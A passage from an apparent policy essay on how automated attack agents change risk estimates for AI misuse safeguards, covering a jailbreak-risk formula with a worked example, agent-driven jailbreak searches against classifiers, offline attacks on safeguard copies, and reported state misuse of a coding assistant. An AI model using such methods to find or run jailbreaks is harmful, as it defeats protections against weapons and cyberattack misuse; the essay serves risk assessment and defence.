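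Clymer and colleagues instead propose to calculate the risk. Their red-teamers record how many harmful requests they get answered as they spend more hours on the safeguards. The developer extends the results into a curve and adds it to the time an attacker would need without any safeguards. Annual risk is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep going. The uplift is this risk minus the risk if nobody had released the assistant.

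Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying success. If *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*.

An invented example shows how much can depend on *E*. Ten people a year attempt something that needs 100 answers, at five a day. A tenth of those who get all the answers succeed. Without the assistant, there would be 0.02 successes a year. The safeguards add 60 days when people attack by hand and 20 days when they use an agent.

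| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Safeguards, attack by hand | 80 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Safeguards, attack with an agent | 40 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The agent cuts the evasion time to a third and multiplies the uplift by six, because many more people are willing to spend 40 days than 80. The effect could be much larger or smaller if patience were distributed differently among attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that their inputs are highly uncertain, and attackers' patience must be among the hardest to estimate.

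### Assumptions that automated attackers weaken

Agents most weaken the assumption that time measures effort. In Clymer's model, the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. That makes sense when a person has to try jailbreaks by hand. An agent can work while its owner sleeps, so 20 days of its work may not discourage anyone. The developer would need a second curve for money, which matters because Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. Agents could also attract people who would not have tried before, raising the number of attempts, which the model holds fixed.

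The safety case also requires the red team to be more capable than novice attackers. A novice with a good agent might do better than a human red team, as Anvil did. The framework can accommodate this because it already requires the red team to have at least the resources novices have. A developer following it in 2026 would have to give its red team the best available attack agent and raise its estimate of novices' ability whenever a better open-weight model appears.

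Anthropic's argument depends more on who finds a jailbreak first. The company thought a private jailbreak was unlikely to help an attacker for long, because the attacker would have to find it well before any bounty hunter or anyone who posts jailbreaks online. Anvil beat the best bounty submissions within two days on nearly every question, so someone with a comparable agent might find one that early. However, Anvil could see the classifier's scores and ran on an unrestricted Claude model. Bounty hunters can also use agents, and $26,000 is a much better reward for two days of computing than for 50 hours of skilled work.

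Other obstacles are likely to last longer. In the 2025 contest, even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader. An agent can do those rounds by itself, but a real attacker has no grader that has the correct answers. A novice who can't recognise a correct answer could end up with an agent that revises its answers in the wrong direction.

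The time needed to build a weapon also protects the public, even if the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appeared suddenly and that nobody could fix. With their example settings, annual risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still had months of work to do. The developer promises to respond within a month of identifying the danger, which leaves about two months to notice it.

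That calculation barely changes if an agent finds the jailbreak in a day instead of a month, but it would fail if the jailbreak were private and the developer took three months to notice it. It also fails for harm that can be done in days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are probably this fast.

### The balance between attack and defence

An attacker needs only one success and can choose the weakest target that is capable enough. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others take about five hours. An attacker can also wait for better tools, or search for attacks offline where no developer can watch, as GPT-Red did with a simulated vending machine. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues argue for adaptive testing because attackers have the advantage of moving second. Howe, Mckenzie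 and Hollinsworth found that, on the models they tested, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did.

Defenders have advantages that those experiments mostly left out. A developer can attack its own model before anyone else has access, using the classifier's scores and a stronger attacker than the public can get. One patch to a hosted model protects every user at once. The developer can also monitor traffic, and Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, although this has "real costs" with customers. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and aims to make the search very expensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

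Davies's team has broken every system it has tested, but needs much longer where developers have invested in safeguards. How long a safeguard holds also seems to depend on where the attacker searches for an attack. If the attacker has to send thousands of requests to the developer's servers, the developer can see the search, ban accounts and change the safeguard before the search finishes. This advantage shrinks as agents learn to succeed in a few hundred requests. It disappears if the attacker can do nearly all the work on a copy of the safeguard, which is a good reason for developers not to publish the classifiers that guard their products. Developers cannot patch an open-weight model, so its safeguard lasts only until somebody finds the first good attack.

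### Evidence from real attacks

Criminals and states already use AI agents to attack computer networks. Oathout and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

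These cases provide little evidence about attack agents and model safeguards. The group that used Anthropic's tool evidently got help that the safeguards should have blocked, but that does not mean an agent found the way past them. The cases do show that well-funded attackers will hand long, technical work to an agent, and searching for a jailbreak is that kind of work.

Anthropic's figures on attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its models are more relevant because they come from real traffic. Before Anthropic added later safeguards, roughly a fifth to a third of the attempts it identified succeeded, so people outside the company are making serious attacks on safeguards. The published rates do not separate attacks by agents from those by simple scripts or people typing.

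Public reports would probably miss many of the cases that matter most. An attacker with a working private jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a developer may not notice it or may prefer not to describe it. Developers could narrow this gap by publishing how many of the attacks they detect appear to come from agents, how many requests each attack took before they caught it, and how both numbers change each quarter. Those figures would also give forecasters the growth rate they now have to guess.
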